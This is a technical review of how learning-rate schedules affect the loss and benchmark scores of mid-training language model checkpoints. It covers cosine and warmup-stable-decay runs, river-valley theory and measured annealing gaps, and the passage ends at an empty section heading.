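# Unannealed checkpoints and loss curves as measures of what a language model has learned

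## What a loss curve and a mid-training checkpoint record

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of making a large language model. A network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, processes trillions of words of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. A run takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights along the way. Developers, academics and safety evaluators use these copies and the curve of the model's prediction error to judge what the model has learned so far. Both can lead them to underrate the model, because the training program changes the weights in large steps for most of a typical run. A model saved during this period predicts text worse, and often does worse on tests, than the same model after a short final phase in which the steps shrink towards zero.

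### Loss, training steps and checkpoints

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Do that for each token the model had to predict, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

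L = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.1 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.02 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their mean, 2.30, is the loss in nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 10, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Papers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

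A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores vary with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which makes models from different families hard to compare. Within a single run, the tokenizer stays the same, and so does the text if the developer measures loss on a held-out sample, which is fixed and kept out of training. Training loss is computed on whatever data the model is training on at that moment, so it jumps when the developer changes the mixture of data.

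A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with known answers, such as MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. Raschka writes that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although the two have so far moved together surprisingly well.

In one training step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text. From the loss on that batch the training program computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the loss. An optimizer, usually some version of an algorithm named Adam, turns the gradient into a proposed update. The program then scales that update by the learning rate:

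new weights = old weights − learning rate × update

In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens over about 55,000 steps, with batches of 1.8 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.0008. Each batch is a tiny sample of the data, so its gradient points partly towards better prediction in general and partly towards fitting the quirks of that batch. A high learning rate magnifies both parts of the update.

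A checkpoint is a copy of the weights after a given training step. It contains both the general learning from the run so far and the noise from the latest updates, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the two. A reader has to know the learning rate at that step to interpret the checkpoint.

### Two schedules

A schedule sets the learning rate for every training step. Nearly all schedules start with a warmup, which raises the rate from zero to its peak, because gradients are large in a newly initialized network and full-size steps could ruin the run. Schedules differ in how they set the rate after warmup.

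The cosine schedule starts to lower the rate as soon as warmup ends. With peak M, minimum m, warmup length W and total length T, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the rate at step t as

r(t) = m + ½ (M − m) (1 + cos(π (t − W) / (T − W)))

The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose learning rate rose to 8 × 10⁻⁵, followed a cosine down to 8 × 10⁻⁷, and then fell linearly to zero.

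Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, named the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a final cooldown. NVIDIA (2026) used it for a 20-trillion-token run described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The rate climbed to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 200 billion tokens, stayed there until 15 trillion, and fell to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ over the last 5 trillion. The fall followed a square-root curve, so it was fast at first and then slowed. After a fraction x of the cooldown, the rate was roughly M × (1 − √x), where M is the peak rate.

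The formulas give the learning rate at any point of the two runs, and with it the condition of a checkpoint saved there.

| Run | Moment | Learning rate | Share of peak | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (cosine) | a quarter of the way down the cosine | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% | close to raw |
| Llama 3 405B (cosine) | halfway | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 50% | partly cooled |
| Llama 3 405B (cosine) | three quarters | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% | partly cooled |
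| Llama 3 405B (cosine) | end of the final straight line | 0 | 0% | cooled |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (WSD) | 5 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | raw |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (WSD) | 15 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | raw |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (WSD) | 16.25 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 50% | partly cooled |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (WSD) | 20 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% | cooled |

NVIDIA worked with checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart, and at that spacing about 600 of the run's 800 come before the cooldown. Most checkpoints from a WSD run are therefore unannealed, and those between warmup and cooldown are all unannealed to the same degree. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run has already gone through part of the decay, so two checkpoints from the same run differ both in how much text the model had been trained on and in how far the learning rate had fallen. Even the last checkpoint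 of a cosine run may not be fully annealed, because many developers stop the decay at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The survey lists one model, OLMo 2 13B, whose developer added a separate linear decay to zero afterwards.

A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run has a higher loss than it would if the schedule had ended there, because the learning rate has only partly decayed. Hu and colleagues trained a model of 36 million weights with cosine schedules of several lengths and compared the losses at four points. At each point, the schedule that ended there had the lowest loss, and longer schedules, whose learning rates were still higher, did worse. Hägele and colleagues found the same and warned that extrapolating a cosine run's loss curve past its end overestimates further improvement, because the falling learning rate produces much of the improvement late in the run.

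With WSD, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance when the run will end. The developer can copy any checkpoint from the constant phase and cool the copy, called a cooled branch, while the main run continues at the high learning rate. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports a small run with cooldowns starting at steps 80,000, 120,000 and 170,000, each lasting 5,000 or 10,000 steps.

### The drop in loss during a cooldown

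On a WSD run, the loss falls quickly at first, then slowly for most of the run, then steeply once the learning rate starts to fall. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the loss during this cooldown quickly matched or fell below that of a cosine run of the same length. A cooldown over 10% of the tokens was enough for the full effect, but 2.5% was too short. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) report the same shape in a language model with 160 million weights and an image classifier with only 334,000. The effect therefore does not seem specific to language, although the image network needed a longer cooldown to match its cosine run.

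Some of these drops have causes other than the learning rate. Developers often save their best data for the end of training, and NVIDIA switched to a higher-quality mixture at about 15 trillion tokens, when the cooldown began. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, notes that its drop coincided with a falling rate, a new data mixture and longer training passages, and that the curve cannot separate their effects. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, attributes its sharp drop to better data, though the learning rate was falling to zero over the same steps. Better data may well have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation in general, since *Lost in Backpropagation* reports considerable gains from cooldowns on the same data, and Hägele and colleagues also kept their mixture unchanged.

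Hu and colleagues tracked the largest changes in the weights of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. These changes were large before the cooldown, when the loss hardly fell, and small during it, when the loss fell fast.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, offer an explanation for this. They conjecture that the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its altitude, is shaped like a deep valley with steep sides and a river that descends very gently along the bottom. At a high learning rate, noisy updates bounce the model between the hillsides while it also moves downstream. Its loss is the altitude of the river at that point plus its height above the river. Larger steps move it downstream faster but keep it higher up the sides. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the model sinks towards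 the river, so progress it had already made downstream shows up in the loss. Wen and colleagues prove results of this kind for landscapes that meet certain assumptions, but whether the loss of a real language model meets them is an empirical question.

### The annealing gap

The annealing gap in loss is a raw checkpoint's loss minus its loss after a cooldown (also called annealing), measured on the same text. A positive gap means the raw loss overstated the model's error. In the river-valley picture, the gap is mostly the raw checkpoint's height above the river.

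In *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on pretraining small language models, a run that kept its learning rate constant to the end finished with a training loss of 3.188. A run that spent its last 20% on a cooldown finished at 3.125, which is 0.063 nats, or 2%, lower. These are single readings and probably noisy, since a run with a 10% cooldown finished at 3.234, worse than the run with no cooldown.

The cooldown adds training tokens, so some of the fall in loss would come from ordinary learning. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the cooled model would have trained on 5 trillion tokens on top of the raw model's 15 trillion. Comparing the cooled branch with the main run at the same token count, as *IMU-1* in effect does, removes most of that contribution. A checkpoint also has no single annealing gap, because the gap depends on the cooldown's schedule and data. Hägele and colleagues found that longer cooldowns helped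 up to about 20% of the run, and that a square-root decay worked better than a linear one.

Higher benchmark scores are better, so the benchmark gap is the cooled score minus the raw score, and a positive gap again means that the raw checkpoint understated the model's ability. This gap has to be measured separately rather than converted from the loss gap. A multiple-choice question counts as right only when the right option gets the highest probability, so a general improvement in probabilities can change many answers or none. In the billion-weight model of Hägele and colleagues, some benchmark scores began to rise when the cooldown started and others did not. In their experiments, decaying a cosine schedule to zero instead of a tenth of the peak learning rate improved the loss, but the billion-weight model's combined benchmark score was slightly lower with the full decay (45.88) than without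 it (46.26).

### Who relies on these readings

Developers and outside evaluators use loss curves and mid-training checkpoints to track capability. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. NVIDIA evaluated weighted averages of many checkpoints, with weights that imitate a learning-rate decay, rather than relying on raw checkpoints alone to judge its training run.

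Researchers who study how models develop during training want to know in what order abilities appear and how suddenly. They run the same tests on a long series of checkpoints from one run, often one that somebody else trained and released, and they rarely get to choose the learning rate schedule. An ability that seems to appear late may have appeared when the learning rate fell.

A third use is early warning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Small differences in loss would matter a lot under this proposal. In *Interpreting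 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. The 0.063 gap in *IMU-1* would equal nearly three years of progress at the older rate and about five months at the newer one. That gap comes from a far smaller model and different text, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but a gap near that size could put a run on the wrong side of a limit.

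These readers all need to know when a raw reading is misleading, in which direction and by how much. If the gap between raw and annealed readings were the same at every point of every run, raw readings would be too pessimistic by a fixed amount. Trends and rankings would still hold, and one cooldown would be enough to measure the correction. If the gap grows during training, or differs between models or abilities, readers of a raw curve can also misjudge the pace of progress, the order in which abilities appear, or which of two runs is ahead.

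## What theory says about progress hidden by a high learning rate

Whether the annealing gap stays constant during a run depends on what produces it. Wen and colleagues formalized their river-valley conjecture in theorems that give a formula for the gap, which we can use to work out what changes in a training run would alter the gap.

### The assumptions and the two theorems

The definition of a river valley uses curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in some direction. Curvature is high across a steep-sided valley and close to zero along its floor. Wen and colleagues define the river as a curve through the space of weights on which the gradient always points along the direction of lowest curvature, so a model on the river can go downhill only by going downstream. They also require the curvature to be much higher in every direction across the valley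 than along the river, and the river to turn slowly. Their simplest example has two weights, x and y, and the loss ½γx² − y. This is a straight trough with curvature γ across it and a floor that slopes down as y increases.

The result for training on random batches needs further assumptions. The river must be a straight line, the curvature of the walls may change only slowly, and the gradient noise must have the same variance σ² in every direction across the valley and zero variance along the river. Wen and colleagues expect the result to hold for a river with bends too, but do not prove it.

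Theorem 3.4 covers the stable phase of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain method that uses the batch gradient itself as the update. Let R(s) be the loss at the point that a smooth, noise-free descent along the river reaches after time s. With d weights and a constant learning rate η, the expected loss after k steps is, apart from small errors,

R(ηk) + (d − 1)ησ²/2

The first term is the river's altitude at the point the model has reached, and the second is the model's average height above the river. The distance the model travels in k steps and its average height are both proportional to the learning rate.

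Theorem 3.5 covers the cooldown. From step k₀ onwards the rate is η/(2 + (k − k₀)ηγ), so it halves at once and then falls more and more slowly. Writing η_k for the rate at step k, the expected loss is at most

R(ηk₀ + sum of the rates since k₀) + (d − 1)η_kσ²/2

again apart from small errors. The height above the river now shrinks in step with the learning rate, and the model still moves a little further downstream. If distance follows the sum of the learning rates, a cooldown that falls to zero in a straight line moves the model half as far downstream as the main run goes in the same steps. A gap measured at equal token counts therefore comes out slightly smaller than the height of the bouncing.

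### The excess loss in one direction

The height term follows from a short calculation for a single direction across the valley. Let x be the distance from the floor and h the curvature, so that the excess loss is ½hx². One step of SGD gives

new x = x − η(hx + g)

where g is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The hx part pulls the weight back towards the floor, and g knocks it away again. Let V be the average of x². Each step multiplies V by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²σ²:

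new V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²

The bouncing settles when V stops changing, which happens at V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average excess loss, ½hV, is then

ησ²/(2(2 − ηh))

or roughly ησ²/4 when ηh is small. (If ηh exceeds 2, every step overshoots the floor by more than the last and the weight never settles.)

Adding up d − 1 directions gives (d − 1)ησ²/4, half the figure in Theorem 3.4. The theorem's constant appears to be a mistake, because the proof uses hx² for the loss near the floor where it should use ½hx². Theorem 3.5 has the right constant, since its schedule starts at η/2, and half of (η/2)σ² is again ησ²/4. The mistake does not affect how the gap depends on the learning rate or the noise.

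Curvature barely affects the result. A steeper wall keeps the weight closer to the floor but adds more loss per unit of distance, and the two effects almost cancel. With the invented values η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, a wall with h = 1 adds 0.00251 to the loss, and a wall ten times as sharply curved adds 0.00263. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a cooldown can remove roughly the same amount of loss however long the stable phase has lasted.

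Curvature affects how long the cooldown must be. At η = 0.01, the excess bouncing left over from a higher rate shrinks by nine tenths in about 11 steps where h = 10, and in about 115 steps where h = 1. After a very short cooldown, the weights have settled along the steepest directions but are still bouncing along the gentler ones. This may be why a cooldown over 2.5% of the tokens was too short in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

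### What changes for Adam

Developers rarely train language models with plain SGD. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to gradient descent with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. Adam also uses momentum, and it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Without its running averages, Adam reduces to sign descent, in which every weight moves by η at each step, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

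Liu, Liu and colleagues worked out where sign descent settles. When noise dominates, the gradient has the right sign only slightly more often than the wrong one, and the average step towards the floor is about √(2/π) × ηhx/σ. The balance becomes

new V ≈ V − 2√(2/π)(ηh/σ)V + η²

and the excess loss settles at √(π/32) × ησ, or about 0.31ησ per direction. It is still proportional to the learning rate and still independent of curvature, but it now grows with σ instead of σ². *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) arrives at the same contrast between the two methods by a different derivation. In practice this matters when the batch size changes. A batch four times as large halves σ, which would cut the gap to a quarter under SGD but only to a half under sign descent.

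Real Adam lies outside both derivations, so Liu, Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, using ordinary Adam. They held the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁴ and let it fall over the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps to a different final value in each run. Except at the lowest final rates, the validation loss followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate

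The line gives a loss of 3.211 with no cooldown and 3.151 at a final rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, where the best result came, a gap of about 0.06 nats. Final rates below that made the loss worse, which they attribute to the rate falling too fast for the bouncing to die down. This is one small model, but the formula predicts a straight line, and the gap is close to the 0.063 nats in *IMU-1*.

### Errors of level, slope and rank

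Taking a raw loss at face value underrates the model by the whole gap. In the valley picture, the error is always in this direction because bouncing adds loss on average.

The slope of a raw loss curve is correct as long as the gap between raw and cooled loss stays constant, because the gap cancels when one checkpoint's loss is subtracted from another's. In an invented example, the raw loss falls from 2.70 to 2.66 while the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.06. The cooled loss falls from 2.62 to 2.60, so half of the apparent progress came from the shrinking gap. A growing gap would hide progress instead.

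The most obvious cause of a changing gap is a change in the learning rate. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) roughly halved the rate 40,000 steps into a 100,000-step run, and the loss dropped suddenly. Someone unaware of the cut could easily mistake the drop for a burst of learning.

The gap can also change while the learning rate is constant. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the relevant noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They predicted that increasing the batch size late in training would have much the same effect as decaying the learning rate, and the two gave comparable performance in their experiments. Developers who increase the batch size in stages are therefore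 partly annealing the model with each increase.

The size of the weights also matters. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, defined the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. They built pairs of runs in which the learning rates and the weights differed greatly but the effective rate matched at every step. Across 26 comparisons, on models of up to a billion parameters, the paired loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025. In one of these settings, changing only the random seed moved the curve by 0.011 to 0.016. If the size of the weights grows by a quarter at a constant learning rate, the effective rate falls by a fifth, and the gap should shrink with it.

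Such drifts distort the slope more as a run gets longer, because real progress slows down. Late in the constant phase, Schaipp and colleagues needed about 6,000 steps to lower the loss by 0.01 in a 100,000-step run, and about 14,500 in a 200,000-step run. A drift of 0.01 in the gap would look like that many steps of training.

Comparisons between runs are riskier still. Consider two invented runs at the same token count, with A at a higher learning rate than B:

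| | Run A | Run B | Run with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 2.60 | 2.56 | B, by 0.04 |
| Cooled loss | 2.51 | 2.53 | A, by 0.02 |
| Gap | 0.09 | 0.03 | |

A's raw loss is 0.04 higher than B's, but its gap is 0.06 larger, so the ranking reverses when the gaps are subtracted. Someone who stopped the run with the higher raw loss would stop A, which is further downstream. If the runs differ only in learning rate and the gap is proportional to it, A's learning rate is three times B's.

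Using the same schedule for both runs does not always solve this, because by the formulas above, two optimizers can have different gaps at the same learning rate. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that one method may lead during the stable phase while another gains more from the decay. *ZEMA* (2026), which compares optimizers on a cosine schedule, treats mid-run comparisons as unaffected by the unfinished decay because the optimizers share a schedule. That is fair for raw losses, but may not hold for the losses the optimizers would reach after the decay.

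In practice, researchers have repeatedly seen runs with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, start with a higher loss than runs without it and later reach a lower loss. Liu, Zheng and colleagues call this reversal delayed acceleration and reproduced it by controlling the size of the weights directly. They trace it to the effective learning rate.

### When a raw curve can be trusted

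Within a single run, the raw curve should stay a constant distance above the cooled curve once the bouncing has settled after warmup, provided that the learning rate, batch size, data mixture and overall size of the weights stay constant. Under these conditions, one can compare two checkpoints or estimate the pace of progress without cooling either checkpoint. The same is true of two runs of one model that differ only in the order of the data. Models of different sizes, or models trained on different text, have different gradient noise and a different number of steep directions, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same gap between their raw and cooled curves. A cosine run never meets the conditions because its learning rate falls throughout. The theorems also apply only to loss and give no formula for benchmark scores.

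### How well real loss surfaces fit the picture

Wen and colleagues tested the valley shape on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They mixed the weights of two checkpoints from the constant phase, at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss of the mixtures. The mixtures had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as expected if the checkpoints sat on opposite walls of the valley. They then cooled a copy of the 20-billion-token checkpoint for 5 billion tokens. Between the original checkpoint and the cooled copy, the loss fell smoothly with no dip. Belloni and colleagues found the same dip and smooth fall in their language model and their small image network. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plots the loss over a plane through the weights and also shows a valley at the start of the cooldown, though a fainter one towards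 the end.

These tests confirm the bouncing, but they are weak evidence for a separate river, since noisy steps around the bottom of an ordinary bowl would also produce a dip in the loss between checkpoints. In its review of earlier work, *AMUSE* (2026) describes experiments that better support the division between steep and flat directions. Updates restricted to the few steepest directions failed to lower the training loss, while updates restricted to the remaining, flatter directions still lowered it.

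The drop during a cooldown can also occur without a valley. Schaipp and colleagues reproduced it with the theory of convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate minima. They derived an upper limit on how far SGD's loss can be from the best loss after a given number of steps. Plotted over training, this limit closely resembles real loss curves, including the sudden fall. The fall even appeared when they ran gradient descent on a convex problem with two weights. It depends on gradients that do not fade to zero, either because of noise or kinks in the surface.

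The two explanations differ over the stability of the gap. For a constant learning rate, the convex limit is

D²/(2ηT) + ½ηG²(1 + H)

where D is the distance from the starting point to the solution, G bounds the size of the gradients, and H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(T − 1), which grows like the logarithm of T. A cooldown over a fixed share of the run removes the growing part. At a fixed learning rate, then, the difference between the uncooled and cooled limits keeps widening, by about 0.35ηG² with each doubling of the run, whereas the valley formula keeps the gap constant. Both limits are worst cases for SGD, and real runs may stay well inside them, so this is no proof that real gaps grow. It does mean that a constant gap is something to check on each run.

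Walls and floor may also interact. The model surface of Liu, Liu and colleagues has the loss c(y) + ½a(y)x², with y the position along the river and a(y) the curvature of the walls there. Once the bouncing has settled under SGD, the average slope along the river is

c′(y) + (ησ²/4) × a′(y)/a(y)

where the dash marks the rate of change along y. The second term pushes the model away from stretches with steeper walls, and more strongly at a higher learning rate. If the valley narrows downstream, bouncing holds the model back, and a cooldown lets it advance as well as sink. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) works with the same kind of surface, and there too the response along the river depends on how quickly the walls steepen. Zhou and colleagues found something compatible in models of up to 170 million weights: noisier training led to wider basins and quieter training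 to deeper ones. The noise seems to influence which valley the model ends up in, so the walls are not fixed scenery.

Some of the drop in loss during a cooldown may be new learning. Belloni and colleagues found that curvature rose as the learning rate fell, and that the first part of the cooldown followed more sharply curved directions than the end of the stable phase. They suggest that smaller steps let the model follow directions it could not use before. Whether the improvement is new or was already there but hidden hardly matters for estimating how good a model the run would produce if it stopped today, because the cooldown delivers the improvement either way. It does matter to a researcher who wants to know when a model gained an ability, since an ability that appears only after the cooldown may not have been in the raw checkpoint at all.

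To explain what the cooldown improves, Wen and colleagues suggest that predictable tokens, such as facts, shape the river, while tokens with many plausible alternatives shape the walls. In an artificial language of cities and residents' names, they proved that the total curvature belonging to a city, at the best weights, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. This total is 0.18 for a city where 90% of people are called Ken and the rest share one other name, and 0.90 for a city with ten equally common names.

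They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on this language, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay. The decay helped more on cities with more varied names (a rank correlation of 0.39), but on the most predictable cities the average loss was slightly higher with the decay than without it. If the same holds for ordinary text, a raw checkpoint understates what the model has learned mainly on open-ended continuations and much less on facts.

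## Experiments that measure the same run before and after a cooldown

The theory predicts a gap between raw and cooled loss and suggests what could change it, but its formulas contain noise and curvature terms that developers rarely measure. To find the gap's actual size, researchers lower the learning rate at some point in a run and compare the model before and after.

### Early measurements

In 2024, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 36 million weights at a constant learning rate and saved it after 40, 60 and 80 tokens per weight, or about 1.4, 2.2 and 2.9 billion tokens. They then ran cooldowns of several lengths on copies of each checkpoint, and the loss dropped steeply from all three. They also continued training from an uncooled checkpoint at the high rate and cooled the model later. Its final loss matched that of an equally long cosine run, so the high loss before the cooldown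 did not mean that the run had fallen behind. They reported only losses for these small models, so the results don't show how benchmark scores would have changed.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three learning-rate schedules for a small language model. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run had a higher loss than the others during its constant phase, so someone choosing a schedule at that point would have rejected it. But all three runs finished with essentially the same validation loss and similar benchmark scores.

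Hägele and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text, started the cooldown at 80 billion, and tracked benchmark scores through it. Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, turned upwards when the learning rate began to fall. Scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, did not clearly benefit. The rise on MMLU can't have been large, because the model finished at 30.8% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

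They also mixed the weights from before and after a cooldown in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. The loss fell smoothly as the share of post-cooldown weights increased, and Wen and colleagues later found the same with GPT-2. The cooldown had therefore moved the model to a lower point in the same valley of the loss landscape.

### Separating the learning rate from the extra tokens

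Separating the effect of the lower learning rate from that of the extra training text takes a twin branch, a second copy of the checkpoint that trains on the same tokens while its learning rate stays constant. The total drop in loss then splits into two parts:

loss before − cooled loss = (loss before − twin's loss) + (twin's loss − cooled loss)

The first bracket is ordinary progress from training on more text, and the second is the annealing gap at equal token counts. Ordinary progress can be a large share of the total. At the pace Schaipp and colleagues measured late in their 100,000-step run, it would lower the loss by roughly 0.03 during a cooldown over the last 20,000 steps. If the annealing gap were 0.06, as in the small models of the previous sections, a comparison without a twin would overstate the gap by half.

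A main run that continues past the branch point can serve as the comparison run without a cooldown. Hu et al. and Hägele et al. had such runs, but they mostly compared their cooled models with cosine runs. *Lost in Backpropagation* also continued its main run past the first two cooldowns, but it gives no figures for the gain from cooling down. *IMU-1* includes a run without a cooldown that can serve as a comparison too, though the losses it reports are noisy single readings.

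*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer numbers from larger models, with one billion and eight billion parameters. The researchers trained some models on a WSD schedule that decayed the learning rate over the last quarter of the run, and matching models at a constant rate to the end. The two schedules are identical for the first three quarters, so the models differ only in the final decay. They also continued constant-rate checkpoints into mid-training, a later stage that uses curated text, and either held the rate or lowered it to zero. Both versions trained on the same new text, so the change of data does not explain the difference between them.

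| Model and training | Loss, constant rate | Loss, cooled | Gap in loss | Mean score, constant rate | Mean score, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | 2.431 | 2.360 | 0.071 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | 2.119 | 2.005 | 0.114 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 2.625 | 2.577 | 0.048 | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| 1B, then 150 billion tokens of mid-training | 2.335 | 2.273 | 0.062 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
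| 8B, then 225 billion tokens of mid-training | 2.009 | 1.907 | 0.102 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of mid-training | 2.254 | 2.199 | 0.055 | 43.7 | 42.4 |

The scores in the first three rows are averages over seven multiple-choice tests. Those in the last three are averages over five tests, two of which require the model to write out an answer.

### How the gap in loss varies

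The cooled model had the lower loss in every pair, and the gap was about 1.6 times as large for the 8B model as for the 1B model, both in pretraining and in mid-training. Raw losses therefore understated the larger model's advantage by about an eighth (0.312 at the constant rate, against 0.355 after cooling). This may be partly because Yano and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, for both sizes. Developers usually lower the rate for larger models, which should shrink the gap.

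The 2-trillion-token run used batches four times as large as the 350-billion-token run, and its gap was a third smaller. The theory also predicts a smaller gap, but with a larger reduction of a half for sign descent or three quarters for SGD. The comparison is rough because the two runs were probably evaluated on different validation text, since the longer run ended with a higher loss despite training on nearly six times as much text.

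*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a much steadier gap. These models learn to restore text in which random noise has replaced some of the tokens, instead of predicting one token after another. Annealing lowered their loss by 2.45% (±0.14 percentage points), both across batch sizes and at successive points of a single run. If the percentage is constant, one cooldown would be enough to correct the whole curve. Even the uncorrected curve would exaggerate progress by only about 2.5%, since the gap would shrink only from 0.074 to 0.061 as the raw loss fell from 3.0 to 2.5.

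A steady gap within one run would not be enough to correct other runs, because the gap differs between runs. In the pretraining runs of Yano and colleagues, it was 2.9% of the raw loss for the 1B model, 5.4% for the 8B model and 1.8% for the 1B model with larger batches. They measured each run at a single point, so their results don't show whether the gap stays steady within a run, as it did for the diffusion models.

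### Why benchmark scores often miss the gap

Average scores barely reflected the difference in loss. Yano and colleagues trained six 1B models with decaying schedules (WSD, cosine and linear, each ending at a tenth of the peak rate or at zero). Their losses were within 0.02 of each other, but their average scores ranged from 57.2 to 59.7. The constant-rate model scored 58.0, within that range, although its loss was at least 0.05 higher than any of theirs. Among the 8B models, the constant-rate model had by far the highest loss but outscored all four models with cosine or linear schedules.

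*Don't Pay Attention* (2025), which introduces a language model architecture called Avey, reports a similar mismatch. After 10 billion tokens, the loss was 3.308 with a constant learning rate and 3.218 with a cosine schedule, but the constant-rate model did slightly better on benchmarks. The 0.09 gap in loss is substantial, about 1.5 times the gap in *IMU-1*, and the benchmarks would not have revealed it.

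Individual tests are more informative than the averages. The next table gives the cooled score minus the twin's score, in percentage points, for five of Yano and colleagues' six pairs.

| Test | 1B, 350B tokens | 8B, 500B tokens | 1B, 2T tokens | 1B, mid-training | 8B, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | +1.3 | +3.8 | +2.7 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving a pronoun) | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
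| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | −2.5 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −2.0 | +4.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | +1.7 | −1.9 | −0.5 | | |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | | | | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | | | | +0.7 | +1.1 |

HellaSwag shows the clearest gain. It has about 10,000 questions, so chance moves a score by only about half a point in either direction, and four of the five gains are well above that. ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande have little more than a thousand questions each, so chance can easily move their scores by a point or two. The HellaSwag result fits Wen and colleagues' suggestion that cooling mostly improves predictions where many continuations are plausible. But the test's size may be the simpler explanation, since noise could hide a small real gain on ARC-Challenge.

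The table leaves out the 1B model with 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 500 billion of mid-training because its scores look unreliable. Its GSM8K score fell from 23.1 at the constant rate to 13.7 after the cooldown, which would be a striking reversal. But four of the five scores reported for the cooled model are identical to those of another model with a different pretraining schedule, and the fifth differs by 0.3, so a copying error seems likely. The reversal may still be partly real, because after fine-tuning the cooled model again scored lower on these problems than the constant-rate model, 20.4 against 30.3.

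### Complete short runs against checkpoints of a long run

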